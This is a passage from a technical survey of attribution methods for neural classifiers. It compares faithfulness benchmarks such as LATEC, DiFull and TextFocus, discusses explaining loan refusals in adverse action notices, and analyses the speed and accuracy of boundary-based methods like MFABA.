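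However, Ra-NEM has far less freedom than a search that starts again for each image. One set of weights has to work for all images, and noise in the scores disrupts finely tuned patterns during training. A pattern also has to work with three kinds of filling, which may matter a great deal. In an earlier version of their paper, Zhang and McMillan filled gaps with plain colours during the search and with blur during the insertion test. The unconstrained heatmaps scored 0.511 on VGG16, against 0.656 with the looser filter. Other details changed between the versions, but the result suggests that rerouting may not carry over from one filling to another.

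Two of Ra-NEM's results also differ from those of the unconstrained search. On VGG16, that search beat RISE on insertion by 0.729 to 0.431, whereas Ra-NEM did worse than RISE on the combined score. If Ra-NEM had learned the same shortcuts, one would expect it to do well there. The unconstrained heatmaps were also poor at deletion, whereas removing pixels in Ra-NEM's order changed ResNet-50's prediction after 16.8 percent of the image, earlier than with RISE (24.2 percent) or Integrated Gradients (31.3 percent). Training never directly rewards Ra-NEM for the effect of removing its top pixels, so this is good evidence that the original prediction depended on them. Both arguments are indirect, and the sizes of the two papers' scores are not comparable, since RISE gets 0.532 on VGG16 in one paper and 0.328 in the other.

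Ra-NEM passes the weight-randomisation test, but its heatmaps would change just as much if it had only learned to outline objects, because its masking network works from the classifier's activations and random weights would scramble that input. The pass therefore doesn't help to decide whether the heatmaps depend on the classifier's mechanics, as Møller and colleagues conclude, or on a shortcut such as outlining the object. By contrast, AHA's one-pass heatmap for a given image and class would stay identical after randomisation, because AHA doesn't use the classifier at that stage. In Ra-NEM's average correlation for the test, a value of −0.096 on ConvNeXt partly cancels one of 0.182 on VGG16.

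Measuring ρ for Ra-NEM, on the same images and with the same filling as for the unconstrained search and Grad-CAM, would show whether its high scores come from rerouting. A value near 0.4 would mean that they do not, while one near 0.8 would mean that they come largely from units the original prediction did not rely on. Once the supporting channels are known for an image, each heatmap needs only one more insertion curve. The test should work for the three convolutional classifiers, since Zhang and McMillan found an equally clear gap on a ConvNeXt. It would be of little use for the vision transformer, because when they switched off image patches instead of channels on a similar model, the unconstrained heatmaps scored 0.453, slightly below a version of relevance propagation at 0.467.

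A low ρ would not rule out that Ra-NEM merely outlines objects, since an intact object activates the usual channels whichever part of it the classifier used. A planted shortcut could settle this question. Schinagl and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier on images in which every pair of sunglasses appeared with a small white circle. AHA, trained on the original classifier, at first highlighted the usual features of sunglasses. It shifted towards the circle only after they adjusted it with up to five gradient steps through the new classifier. Ra-NEM could be tested similarly by training its masking network on such a classifier and checking whether the network ranks the circle first.

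## When faithfulness measures disagree: a large benchmark and refused loans

Researchers who test the same heatmaps with different faithfulness measures can end up recommending different attribution methods. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) studies how often the measures conflict. Its benchmark, LATEC, applies 20 measures to 17 attribution methods. Eleven measures test faithfulness, six test whether a heatmap stays stable when the input changes slightly, and three test how few pixels it marks.

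### How often the measures conflict

LATEC covers flat images, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds, which describe an object by points on its surface. It has three datasets and three networks for each kind of input. Some methods work only on transformers, and Klein and colleagues left others out for point clouds, which leaves 378 combinations of method, dataset and network. Pairing each of these with 20 measures gives 7,560 combinations, and they scored 50 inputs for each.

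For each combination of method, dataset and network, the researchers tested whether the ranks from the 11 faithfulness measures were closer together than random ranks would be. On images, they were in 44 percent of cases, averaged over the 14 methods that work on every image network. The ranks passed this test in all nine cases for Expected Gradients and in none for occlusion, which covers one region at a time and records the change in output. Failing the test doesn't prove that the measures contradict each other, because 11 ranks are a small sample, but the agreement is weak. On a ResNet-50, a method's ranks had an average standard deviation of 3.35, compared with about 4 for random ranks from 1 to 14.

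The table shows some of the ranks on images, where 1 is best and 17 is worst. Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of pixels and correlates the fall in output with the sum of their attributions. Deletion and ROAD remove the highest-scoring pixels first, but ROAD fills the gaps from neighbouring pixels.

| Method | Faithfulness correlation | Deletion | ROAD | Mean over all 11 measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
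| DeepLIFT SHAP | 5 | 3 | 9 | 4.8 |
| Expected Gradients | 6 | 4 | 7 | 5.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4 | 1 | 12 | 7.5 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 1 | 8 | 17 | 7.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 9 | 12 | 4 | 8.0 |
| Occlusion | 2 | 15 | 8 | 9.3 |

Guided Backpropagation ranks first on one measure and last on another, so a study that used only one of them could present it as the best or the worst method.

Klein and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to measures that work much like one of the methods being tested. Occlusion ranks third on a measure that blots out whole regions, but only 16th on one that changes small groups of pixels, because it gives neighbouring pixels similar scores and so can't order them well. RISE may have had a similar advantage in the deletion test.

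### Why Expected Gradients came out ahead

To combine the measures, Klein and colleagues take the median score over the 50 inputs and average the medians over the nine pairs of dataset and network. They then rank the methods separately on each measure and report the mean and standard deviation of each method's ranks. Ranking lets them combine a correlation, which lies between −1 and 1, with a squared error that has no upper limit. The standard deviation helps readers spot methods that have a good mean rank but rank very badly on some measures.

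They recommend Expected Gradients as the method to try first. It works like Integrated Gradients, but it draws many baselines from a sample of inputs instead of using a single one:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

The average runs over random baselines x′ and random positions α between 0 and 1. In the earlier example f = x₁·x₂, the baseline (0, 0) led to the attributions (½, ½) and the baseline (1, 0) led to (0, 1). If both baselines are equally likely, Expected Gradients gives the average of the two, (¼, ¾). LATEC used 40 samples for Expected Gradients and 30 steps for Integrated Gradients, so the two methods took a similar amount of computation.

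Expected Gradients had the best mean robustness rank on images, 4.2, but DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT's results over several reference inputs, beat it on faithfulness. When Klein and colleagues ranked the methods separately for convolutional networks and for transformers, Expected Gradients came first on faithfulness in both. On point clouds its mean faithfulness rank was 8.0 out of 14, slightly worse than the middle. Its strength is that it rarely does badly. Its worst faithfulness rank on images was 11, and every other method ranked worse than that at least once.

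Averaging over baselines is a plausible reason, though no experiment in the paper isolates the cause. The measures replace missing pixels with different values, so a method with one baseline may suit only some of them. Averaging also smooths out noise, which should help with robustness.

However, the mean rank depends on which measures it includes. Klein and colleagues found that insertion, deletion and pixel flipping rank the methods similarly to each other, as do faithfulness correlation and another correlation measure, but the mean counts all five separately. If each of these two groups counts only once, DeepLIFT SHAP stays first on images with a mean rank of 5.1. But Expected Gradients' lead over gradient × input shrinks from 1.2 ranks to less than 0.2.

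LATEC had LIME estimate the importance of 196 patches from only 10 altered copies of each image. LIME's poor mean rank of 14.7 is therefore weak evidence of how it performs with a normal number of copies. The benchmark also discards negative attributions, because some methods don't produce any. An attribution of (1, −1) becomes (1, 0), which no longer satisfies completeness, so measures that check the values aren't testing the numbers the method produced.

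### Other benchmarks

A few months before LATEC, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) published *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, which compared 14 methods on eight image datasets. The methods included Expected Gradients, although Klein and colleagues write that no related study had examined it. The paper also found that different measures seem to track different properties of a heatmap.

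Klein and colleagues report that rankings usually carry over from one dataset to another, while Gevaert and colleagues advise computing the measures afresh for every application. Part of the difference may come from averaging, since a mean over 11 measures varies less than any one of them. The datasets of Gevaert and colleagues also vary more than LATEC's, ranging from small grey digits to full-size photographs. Even in LATEC, rankings sometimes change between datasets. For example, occlusion has mean faithfulness ranks of 5, 9 and 13 on the three sets of medical scans.

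Gevaert and colleagues also found that DeepLIFT SHAP does not always beat plain DeepLIFT, which takes less computation. LATEC confirms this, with the SHAP version ranking higher on images but lower on medical scans and point clouds.

A later benchmark supports using many reference inputs. Katakam tested five methods on artificial tables of data. The version of SHAP that averages over 200 reference inputs recovered the intended attributions better than Integrated Gradients on all three tasks. It took about 33 seconds per task, and Integrated Gradients took 2.

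Some of the measures also need a lot of computation. Gevaert and colleagues used 1,000 forward passes per heatmap to compute infidelity, a faithfulness measure. To measure robustness, they recomputed each heatmap for 50 altered images. For Integrated Gradients with 50 steps, this takes 2,500 forward and 2,500 backward passes per image. LATEC used 50 samples for infidelity and 10 for the same robustness measure, which saves computation but makes each score noisier.

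### Three measures and one short review

Three widely used measures show how such conflicts arise. Yeh and colleagues introduced infidelity in 2019. It treats an attribution a as a prediction of how the output will change when the input changes, and averages the squared error of that prediction:

infidelity = E[(a·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here I is a random change that the tester subtracts from the input, and a·I is the sum of the products aᵢIᵢ. Lower infidelity is better. The scores must be rates per unit of input, like a gradient. For a linear model f = w·x, the infidelity is zero when a = w, whereas Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives wᵢxᵢ. The difference disappears if every feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent.

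DeYoung and colleagues defined the other two measures in 2020 for explanations that select a set of words. Sufficiency is the fall in the predicted class's probability when only the selected words remain, and lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the fall when the selected words are deleted, and higher is better. LATEC also uses the name sufficiency, but for a measure of whether inputs with similar heatmaps receive the same prediction.

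Suppose a classifier is given the review "painfully dull, boring". It assigns "negative" a probability of 0.1 with no words or with "painfully" alone, 0.6 with "dull", "boring" or both, and 0.9 with "painfully" together with at least one of the other two. The most important word is "dull" according to one explanation and "painfully" according to another.

| Word named | Probability with only this word | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Probability without this word | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
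|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| "painfully" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

"Dull" scores higher than "painfully" on sufficiency because that word alone makes the review look negative. The order reverses on comprehensiveness, because "boring" compensates when "dull" is removed but nothing compensates when "painfully" is removed.

Even infidelity alone can rank two attributions in opposite orders, depending on how many words the tester deletes. Suppose one attribution scores "painfully", "dull" and "boring" by how much the probability falls when each word alone is deleted, which gives (0.3, 0, 0). Another adds the words in every possible order and averages each word's effect, which gives (0.2, 0.3, 0.3). If the tester deletes one random word at a time, the first attribution has an infidelity of 0 and the second has 0.063. If the tester deletes all three words at once, the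 probability falls by 0.8. The first attribution predicts a fall of 0.3, so its infidelity is 0.25, while the second predicts 0.8, so its infidelity is 0.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of the three measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite order. The paper's example is a model with four yes-or-no features, for which each of three attributions scores best on a different measure. Adding a feature never lowers this model's output, so the conflict doesn't depend on strange model behaviour.

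### Three choices behind every measure

Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight measures in a common form to see where the measures differ. Defining a measure requires three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a success in each comparison, and how to combine the results into one number.

Comprehensiveness and AOPC (the area over the perturbation curve) both count a fall in output as success, but comprehensiveness removes one set of features while AOPC removes progressively more. Another measure perturbs the most important features and counts any change in output as success, including a rise. If deleting a word raises the probability from 0.7 to 0.9, comprehensiveness is −0.2 and this measure is 0.2.

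How a measure combines its results also matters. In the review example, doubling the first attribution to (0.6, 0, 0) leaves its correlation with the one-word falls at 1 but raises its infidelity from 0 to 0.03. Gevaert and colleagues use a version of infidelity that first multiplies all the scores by the factor that fits best. Here that factor is ½, which brings the infidelity back to 0. Two papers can therefore both report infidelity when only one uses a version that penalises scores of the wrong size.

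Shanklin and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement is not measurement error. An explanation that highlights "dull" could mean that this word is enough to produce the prediction, which is true, or that the prediction depends on it, which is false. Faithfulness requires the claim to be accurate, but it doesn't determine which claim is meant. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this has to depend on what the explanation is for.

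If Shanklin and colleagues are right, LATEC's mean ranks combine measures of different things, and adding more measures will not make the mean converge on a method's true faithfulness. Averaging would still help with real measurement error. For example, Deletion and ROAD are meant to measure nearly the same thing using different replacement values, yet Klein and colleagues found their rankings negatively correlated. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the replacement value is part of the claim or part of the procedure for checking it. Their scheme covers only tests that leave the model unchanged, so it excludes ROAR, which retrains the network.

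### Stating the reasons for refusing a loan

Shanklin and colleagues apply their scheme to a case where the law requires an explanation. Since 1976, a lender in the United States that refuses credit has had to send the applicant an adverse action notice with the principal reasons. Under the official interpretation, these reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which in effect requires faithfulness. In 2022 the federal regulator stated that the duty applies fully to complex algorithms. It withdrew that statement in 2025 along with much other guidance, but the requirement still stands.

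Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to select the reasons, and the bank later filed a patent application for it:

1. Group related data into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Switch the factors from the reference to the applicant's values one at a time, in every possible order, and average each factor's effect on the model's score.
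4. Name the factors with the largest averages in the notice.

The score is the log-odds of default, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this procedure picks the notice with the highest value of one faithfulness measure. The measure is the weighted correlation, across groups of factors, between the fall in log-odds when a group is reset to the reference and the share of the notice's factors in that group. A group of n out of m factors is weighted in proportion to 1/(C(m, n)·n·(m − n)), where C(m, n) is the number of groups of that size. With four factors, each single factor and each group of three count twice as much as each pair.

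A refusal notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and it should help the applicant qualify next time. Both purposes favour a reference profile close to the approval threshold. The bank's procedure allows such a profile, but its published illustration uses one at the favourable 75th percentile of every variable.

The choice of comparison profile can change the main reason given for a refusal. Suppose the log-odds rise by 0.02 for each percentage point of available credit that the applicant uses, and by 0.3 for each recent credit application. The applicant uses 90 percent and has made three applications. Compared with a profile at 10 percent and one application, credit use contributes 1.6 and recent applications contribute 0.6, so credit use is the main reason. Compared with a barely approved profile at 80 percent and one application, credit use contributes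 only 0.2 and recent applications still contribute 0.6, so recent applications become the main reason.

Shanklin and colleagues cite the official interpretation to support using a reference near the threshold. One of its two example methods compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, but the other uses the average of all applicants, so the regulation permits such a reference without requiring it. The purpose of the notice is a stronger argument for using one.

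How to treat joint effects is still an open question. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high credit use raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5, each on its own.

| Factor | Average over all orders | Fall if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
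| Recent credit applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons lists missed payments and credit applications, although correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the credit-use figure was recorded wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree in the same example. Correcting both factors in the bank's notice lowers the log-odds by 5.5, while correcting missed payments and credit use lowers them by 7, so the second pair scores higher on comprehensiveness. An applicant whose log-odds are 6 above the approval threshold would still be refused after correcting everything in the bank's notice. But if all factors except the named ones are set to their reference values, the bank's pair keeps 5.5 of the total of 9.5 and the other pair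 keeps only 3, so the bank's pair scores higher on sufficiency.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the 4 points apply when either factor is bad. Correcting only one then changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice, even though together they hurt the applicant more than anything else.

Shanklin and colleagues examine only the comparisons in detail. The definition of success and the use of a correlation also need justifying, which they leave to future work. The notice lists reasons without amounts, which rules out measures like infidelity that check the size of each score.

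### Grids where only one cell counts

Another way to compare methods is to build a case where the correct answer is known. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, used grids of four photographs and computed the share of positive attribution that falls on the cell of the class being explained. A perfect heatmap scores 1 and a uniform one scores 0.25.

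In an ordinary network, this test can penalize a faithful heatmap. If two cells show dogs of different breeds, features of the second dog can raise the score for the first breed, so a faithful heatmap should mark both cells. Rao and colleagues therefore changed the network. In their test, DiFull, each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, so the other three cells cannot affect its output. They also put the same class in two opposite corners to detect methods that mark every object of a class whether or not the network used it.

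Grad-CAM failed because it gives each feature map a single weight for the whole image. A map that responds to butterflies therefore marks both butterflies, although only one can influence the score. RISE gave noisy results because pixels in different cells share its random masks. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input were almost perfect, but the test is easy for them because the gradient of a disconnected cell is exactly zero. Rao and colleagues call DiFull a coarse sanity check because it doesn't test whether the scores within the correct cell are right.

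On ordinary grids, where every cell can affect the output, Integrated Gradients at the pixel level placed positive scores almost as often outside the correct cell as inside it. Much of this is noise. On VGG19, blurring its heatmaps was enough to raise their score above Grad-CAM's. The two methods did about equally well when Rao and colleagues applied both to the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM normally explains only the part of the network after that layer, which is an easier task. LATEC also compares Grad-CAM at a late layer with Integrated Gradients at the pixels, so the choice of layer may explain part of the difference between them.

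Relevance propagation had the best results overall, but only with suitable rules. In the gamma rule, γ sets how much extra weight positive contributions get. The heatmaps were poor up to γ = 0.01 and good from 0.1 upwards. The main configuration used the z⁺ rule, which is the gamma rule in the limit of very large γ, in most convolutional layers. With the z⁺ rule, the signs of the relevance scores at the last layer persist down to the pixels, so a method that locates the right cell at the last layer also locates it in the image.

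This success is consistent with the finding by Sixt and colleagues that, with such combinations of rules, the final layers affect whole regions of the heatmap but not its fine detail. A test that adds up the scores in each cell can't detect errors in the fine detail within a cell. In LATEC, where most faithfulness measures depend on finer differences, relevance propagation tied for 11th of 14 methods on convolutional image networks.

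Its result on DiFull also depends on how the network is written. Consider a network with three ReLU units that computes

f = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₂)

The last two terms always cancel, so x₂ has no influence. At (1, 3) the output is 1. The z⁺ rule ignores the negative contribution and divides the relevance in the ratio 1 to 3, which gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 0.25 and 0.75. Rao and colleagues show that pixels in a disconnected part of an image can also receive relevance.

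### Mosaics of sentences

Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, adapted the grid idea to language. They join several sentences into a mosaic, half of them from the target class and half from other classes, using only sentences that the classifier gets right. An attribution should give positive scores to words in the target sentences and negative scores to words in the others. The TextFocus score is the share of the attribution, ignoring signs in the total, that follows this pattern. (The printed formula omits the absolute values, and without them positive and negative scores in the right places would cancel.)

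For example, suppose the positive attributions in a target sentence add up to 0.6 and the negative ones to −0.1, while in an equally long sentence from another class they add up to 0.1 and −0.2. The score is (0.6 + 0.2)/(0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.8. When the sentences differ in length, Mariotti and colleagues first divide each sentence's sums by its number of words or word pieces.

They tested six methods on three classification tasks and found Integrated Gradients the best overall when they considered both faithfulness and computation. Unlike DiFull, a mosaic does not guarantee that the correct attribution is known. The classifier can combine words across sentences. A negative review may also contain evidence for the positive class, as in "a great cast, wasted", and the test would penalize a faithful method for giving "great" a positive score.

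### Data from a known formula

Katakam generated data with 20 features, of which only five or six affect the label. In the hardest task, one of the three class scores is x₀·x₁ + x₂. To compute the answer key, Katakam multiplied the true formula's slope with respect to each feature by that feature's value, dropped the signs and divided by the total. The table shows the average rank correlation between each method's attributions and this key. Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, filters the gradient using the directions in which gradients vary most over the training data.

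| Method | Linear task | Nonlinear task | Interaction task | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 | 33 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 | 2 |
| Gradient × input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 | 0.01 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 | 14 to 15 |

LIME does well on the linear task, where its linear model fits, and comes last on the other two. The benchmark's answer key also gives some methods an advantage. For x₀·x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1, 1), all three slopes are 1, so the key assigns each feature a third of the attribution. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives ½, ½ and 1, or 25, 25 and 50 percent. These values are exact for that baseline, but the benchmark counts them as wrong. AGOP-IxG, by contrast, multiplies a gradient by the input's distance from the mean, much as the key does.

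The key also describes the formula that produced the data, while the attribution explains a network trained on that data. On the interaction task, Integrated Gradients gave 53 percent of its attribution to irrelevant features. The network had learned all of its training labels, including those that random noise had made wrong, but classified only 84 percent of new examples correctly. It had probably used the irrelevant features to memorise some examples. Gevaert and colleagues point out that an overfitted model can rely on features that carry no useful information, and that a faithful attribution should then include them.

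### How far a known answer helps

The correct answer is most certain in models that nobody would normally use. DiFull guarantees that three cells have no influence by cutting connections, and Rao and colleagues describe it as a constructed setting. They therefore also tested a version that leaves some connections between neighbouring cells, and most results stayed similar. This is some evidence that the failures of Grad-CAM and RISE are not peculiar to DiFull, although the network had classified all the photographs with at least 99 percent confidence. Mosaics and ordinary grids leave the network intact, but the answer they treat as known may be wrong.

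One test in Gevaert and colleagues' study leaves the network unchanged and has a partly known answer. It pastes an adversarial patch, a small pattern designed to change the prediction, onto a photograph and checks whether the highest-scoring pixels cover the patch. The patch caused the change, but the network may have needed only part of it. Such patches also have strong contrasts, so a method that only marks high-contrast areas would do well.

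These tests are more useful for rejecting methods than for choosing between measures. A method that gives a high score to a disconnected photograph is wrong under any definition of faithfulness. In the loan example, different notices score best on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, even though the entire formula is known. A lender would have to decide whether the notice should name the factors that alone can account for most of the score or those whose correction would lower it most.

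## Boundary-based attribution and why it can run slower than an attack

Some attribution methods take their baseline, or their whole path, from an adversarial attack, which changes an image slightly until the classifier gives a wrong answer. This avoids the arbitrary choice of a black or blurred baseline, but it can be very slow. In one comparison, two of these boundary-based methods took more than a hundred times as long as a third that does little more than run the attack. Much of the difference comes from the number of gradients each method computes.

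### Counting gradients

A basic attack repeats a single step:

x ← x + η·sign(∇L(x))

Here L is the loss, which is high when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability, and η is a small step size. Each step requires one gradient computation and moves every pixel by η in the direction that raises the loss. The attack stops when the predicted class changes. *MFABA* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that this typically takes 3 to 10 steps, while Integrated Gradients takes 30 to 200.

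An attack needs so few gradients because it uses them only to choose a direction. When it takes the sign of the gradient, it moves a pixel with a gradient of 0.01 as far as one with a gradient of 0.71, so it makes no difference if either number is off by half. Even a fair number of wrong signs does the attack little harm if the loss still rises. An attribution uses the gradient values themselves, so if a pixel's average gradient is off by half, its score is too.

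One forward pass also shows whether an attack has succeeded. If the label has changed, the attack worked, however inaccurate the gradients were. Integrated Gradients has no equivalent check, because its scores can add up to the correct total even when individual scores are wrong.

The number of steps an attribution needs therefore depends on what it is used for. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) used Integrated Gradients on a language model that rates how goal-directed a text is. The error in the sum kept shrinking until about 300 steps, but comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which depend only on which words rank highest, hardly changed above 50. Someone who needs only the ranking could apparently compute only a sixth as many gradients.

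Attacks with harder goals take longer than 3 to 10 steps. To find the smallest change that fools a network, an attacker has to keep searching after the first success. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*, add that attackers who also want to fool other networks often continue for a few steps after the label changes.

### What changes when the baseline is an adversarial example

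The decision boundary is the surface that separates inputs the classifier assigns to different classes. An adversarial example lies just across this boundary from the original image. It is a reasonable baseline because it changes this network's prediction by construction, so its differences from the original must include whatever caused the change.

However, switching from a black baseline to an adversarial one changes what the attribution explains, from how the image raised the score compared with a black image to which small changes would have tipped the decision.

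Changing the baseline can reverse the ranking of the two investments from the discussion of the plain gradient, where the final capital was 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. From a baseline of zero, the scores were 105,000 and 10,000. An attack to lower the capital would take the same small amount out of each investment, say 100 euros. The scores for that change are 105 and 1,000, so the second investment now ranks first.

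These new scores are proportional to the gradient. For a linear model, a boundary-based method that moves every feature equally far therefore ranks features in the same order as the size of the plain gradient, which Integrated Gradients was meant to improve on. In a deep network the rankings can differ, because the gradient changes on the way to the boundary. In both cases, the method still has the advantage that a black pixel can get a nonzero score, because the attack can brighten it.

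### Two slow methods

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta introduced boundary-based Integrated Gradients in 2021. The method first searches for a point on the decision boundary, then applies ordinary Integrated Gradients along the straight line from that point to the input. It has to compute all the gradients used in the search, plus 30 to 200 more along the line.

Adversarial Gradient Integration, which Pan, Li and Zhu published in the same year, adds up gradients along the curved path of the attack instead of along a straight line. The attack targets a particular wrong class, which can make the path long. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttEXplore* that such an attack may cross the boundaries of several other classes before it reaches its target. For example, an attack meant to change the prediction from husky to teapot may first change it to wolf and then to fox, whereas an attack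 that could end at any wrong class would have stopped at wolf.

These detours also affect what the heatmap explains, because after the first crossing the path runs through images the network no longer classifies as a husky. The gradients there carry little information about what separates a husky from its nearest alternative.

### MFABA reuses the attack's gradients

MFABA, short for "More Faithful and Accelerated Boundary-based Attribution", follows the path of an attack that stops at the first wrong answer. Let x⁽⁰⁾, x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ⁿ⁾ be the images along the way and g⁽ʲ⁾ the gradient of the loss at x⁽ʲ⁾. Pixel i gets the score

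aᵢ = Σⱼ ½·(gᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ + gᵢ⁽ʲ⁺¹⁾)·(xᵢ⁽ʲ⁺¹⁾ − xᵢ⁽ʲ⁾)

Zhu and colleagues derive this from a second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates the change in loss over a step Δ as

g·Δ + ½·ΔᵀHΔ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Computing H for an image would take far too long. But H·Δ is approximately the change in the gradient over the step, g′ − g, where g′ is the gradient after it. Substituting this gives

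g·Δ + ½·(g′ − g)·Δ = ½·(g + g′)·Δ

This is the trapezoidal rule, which approximates an integral by averaging the values at the two ends of each interval. MFABA is therefore a path method that uses the attack's own path and a standard integration rule. A later paper by several of the same researchers describes it as using higher-order derivatives, which require more computation, but the formula no longer contains second derivatives.

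Suppose, for example, that the loss is L = x₁² − x₂ and the attack starts at (1, 1) with steps of 0.5.

| Point | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | (2, −1) |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 1.75 | (3, −1) |
| (2, 0) | 4 | (4, −1) |

The score for x₁ is 0.5·2.5 + 0.5·3.5 = 3, and the score for x₂ is 0.5·1 + 0.5·1 = 1. They add up to 4, which is the rise in the loss. If we used only the gradient at the start of each step, the score for x₁ would be 2.5 and the sum would be 0.5 too low.

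The attack already computed the first two gradients to choose its steps. Only the gradient at the last point requires another backward pass, so an attribution from an attack of n steps takes n + 1 gradients in total. Using the paper's figures for attacks, the total is 4 to 11. Zhu and colleagues stop the attack after 50 steps if the label still hasn't changed, and such an image takes about as many gradients as Integrated Gradients with 50 steps.

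They also compared the trapezoidal rule with the version that uses only the gradient at the start of each step. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the error in the sum fell from 26 percent to about 1 percent, and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it fell from 10 to 4 percent. (The printed formula divides the sum of the scores by the change in loss, which would give 1 for a perfect result, so the reported numbers must be deviations from 1.)

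MFABA can reuse the attack's gradients only because it attributes the same quantity that the attack raises. *IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) builds a similar path, moving the image step by step until the network's internal representation of it resembles that of an image from another class. But it attributes the original class's score, so each step requires one gradient to choose the direction and another to compute the attribution.

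Attributing the loss also avoids a problem with raw class scores. In an example by Zhu and colleagues, an attack changes the scores of three classes from (0.4, 0.5, 0.55) to (0.5, 0.65, 0.6). The prediction switches from the third class to the second, even though the third class's score rises by 0.05. An attribution of that score would explain the rise, but a user would want an explanation of the fall in the third class's probability, from 0.356 to 0.338.

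MFABA mostly can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. The attack moves each pixel in the direction that raises the loss, so the pixel's gradient times its movement is positive, whichever way it moved. A score can be negative only if the pixel's gradient changes sign along the path. In the tabby cat example from the discussion of retraining, a patch of stripes made "tiger" more likely. The attack can raise the loss by weakening the cat's face or by strengthening the stripes, and MFABA gives both positive scores. Integrated Gradients, by contrast, can give the stripes a negative score.

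### Images per second

Zhu and colleagues measured how many heatmaps each method produced per second on one graphics card.

| Dataset and network | Boundary-based Integrated Gradients | Adversarial Gradient Integration | Integrated Gradients | MFABA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 1.35 | 0.14 | 24.6 | 137.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 1.36 | 0.15 | 24.3 | 162.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 6.8 | 51.6 |
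| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 0.32 | 0.21 | 10.4 | 40.0 |

For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, one heatmap took about 2.7 seconds with boundary-based Integrated Gradients, 3.5 seconds with Adversarial Gradient Integration, 0.15 seconds with Integrated Gradients and 0.02 seconds with MFABA.

Zhu and colleagues say in their March 2024 abstract that MFABA is over 101.5142 times faster than "the state-of-the-art attribution algorithms". That figure is relative to boundary-based Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10. MFABA was 4 to 8 times faster than ordinary Integrated Gradients, which most people would otherwise use.

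In the table, boundary-based Integrated Gradients took 18 times as long as ordinary Integrated Gradients on ImageNet with ResNet-50, although both finish with the same calculation on a straight line. If that calculation took equally long in both, finding the boundary took about 95 percent of the boundary-based method's time. The other methods were several times faster on CIFAR's tiny images than on ImageNet, but Adversarial Gradient Integration was slower. The time for a single pass can't explain this, so its attacks probably took more steps on CIFAR.

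The speeds depend on memory as well as computation. Zhu and colleagues processed as many images at once as the GPU could hold, and MFABA needs less memory per image, so it ran with larger batches. For a single image, the comparison could be quite different, because MFABA must finish each step before starting the next, while Integrated Gradients can compute its steps together.

### Better insertion scores, worse deletion scores

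A faster method is of little use if its heatmaps are worse, so the table compares heatmap quality using insertion scores (higher is better) and deletion scores (lower is better) from the same paper. The MFABA scores are for the version that moves pixels in proportion to their gradients.

| Method | Inception-v3 insertion | Inception-v3 deletion | ResNet-50 insertion | ResNet-50 deletion | VGG16 insertion | VGG16 deletion |
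|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.279 | 0.045 | 0.144 | 0.039 | 0.102 | 0.030 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.322 | 0.045 | 0.147 | 0.030 | 0.097 | 0.025 |
| Boundary-based Integrated Gradients | 0.484 | 0.056 | 0.291 | 0.049 | 0.227 | 0.039 |
| Adversarial Gradient Integration | 0.463 | 0.059 | 0.370 | 0.038 | 0.291 | 0.032 |
| MFABA | 0.541 | 0.063 | 0.324 | 0.057 | 0.286 | 0.041 |

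MFABA has the best insertion score on Inception-v3 and the second best on the other two networks. Its deletion score is the worst of the five methods on all three networks, behind even the plain gradient. The methods differ much less in deletion than in insertion, so MFABA would still beat Integrated Gradients on insertion score minus deletion score.

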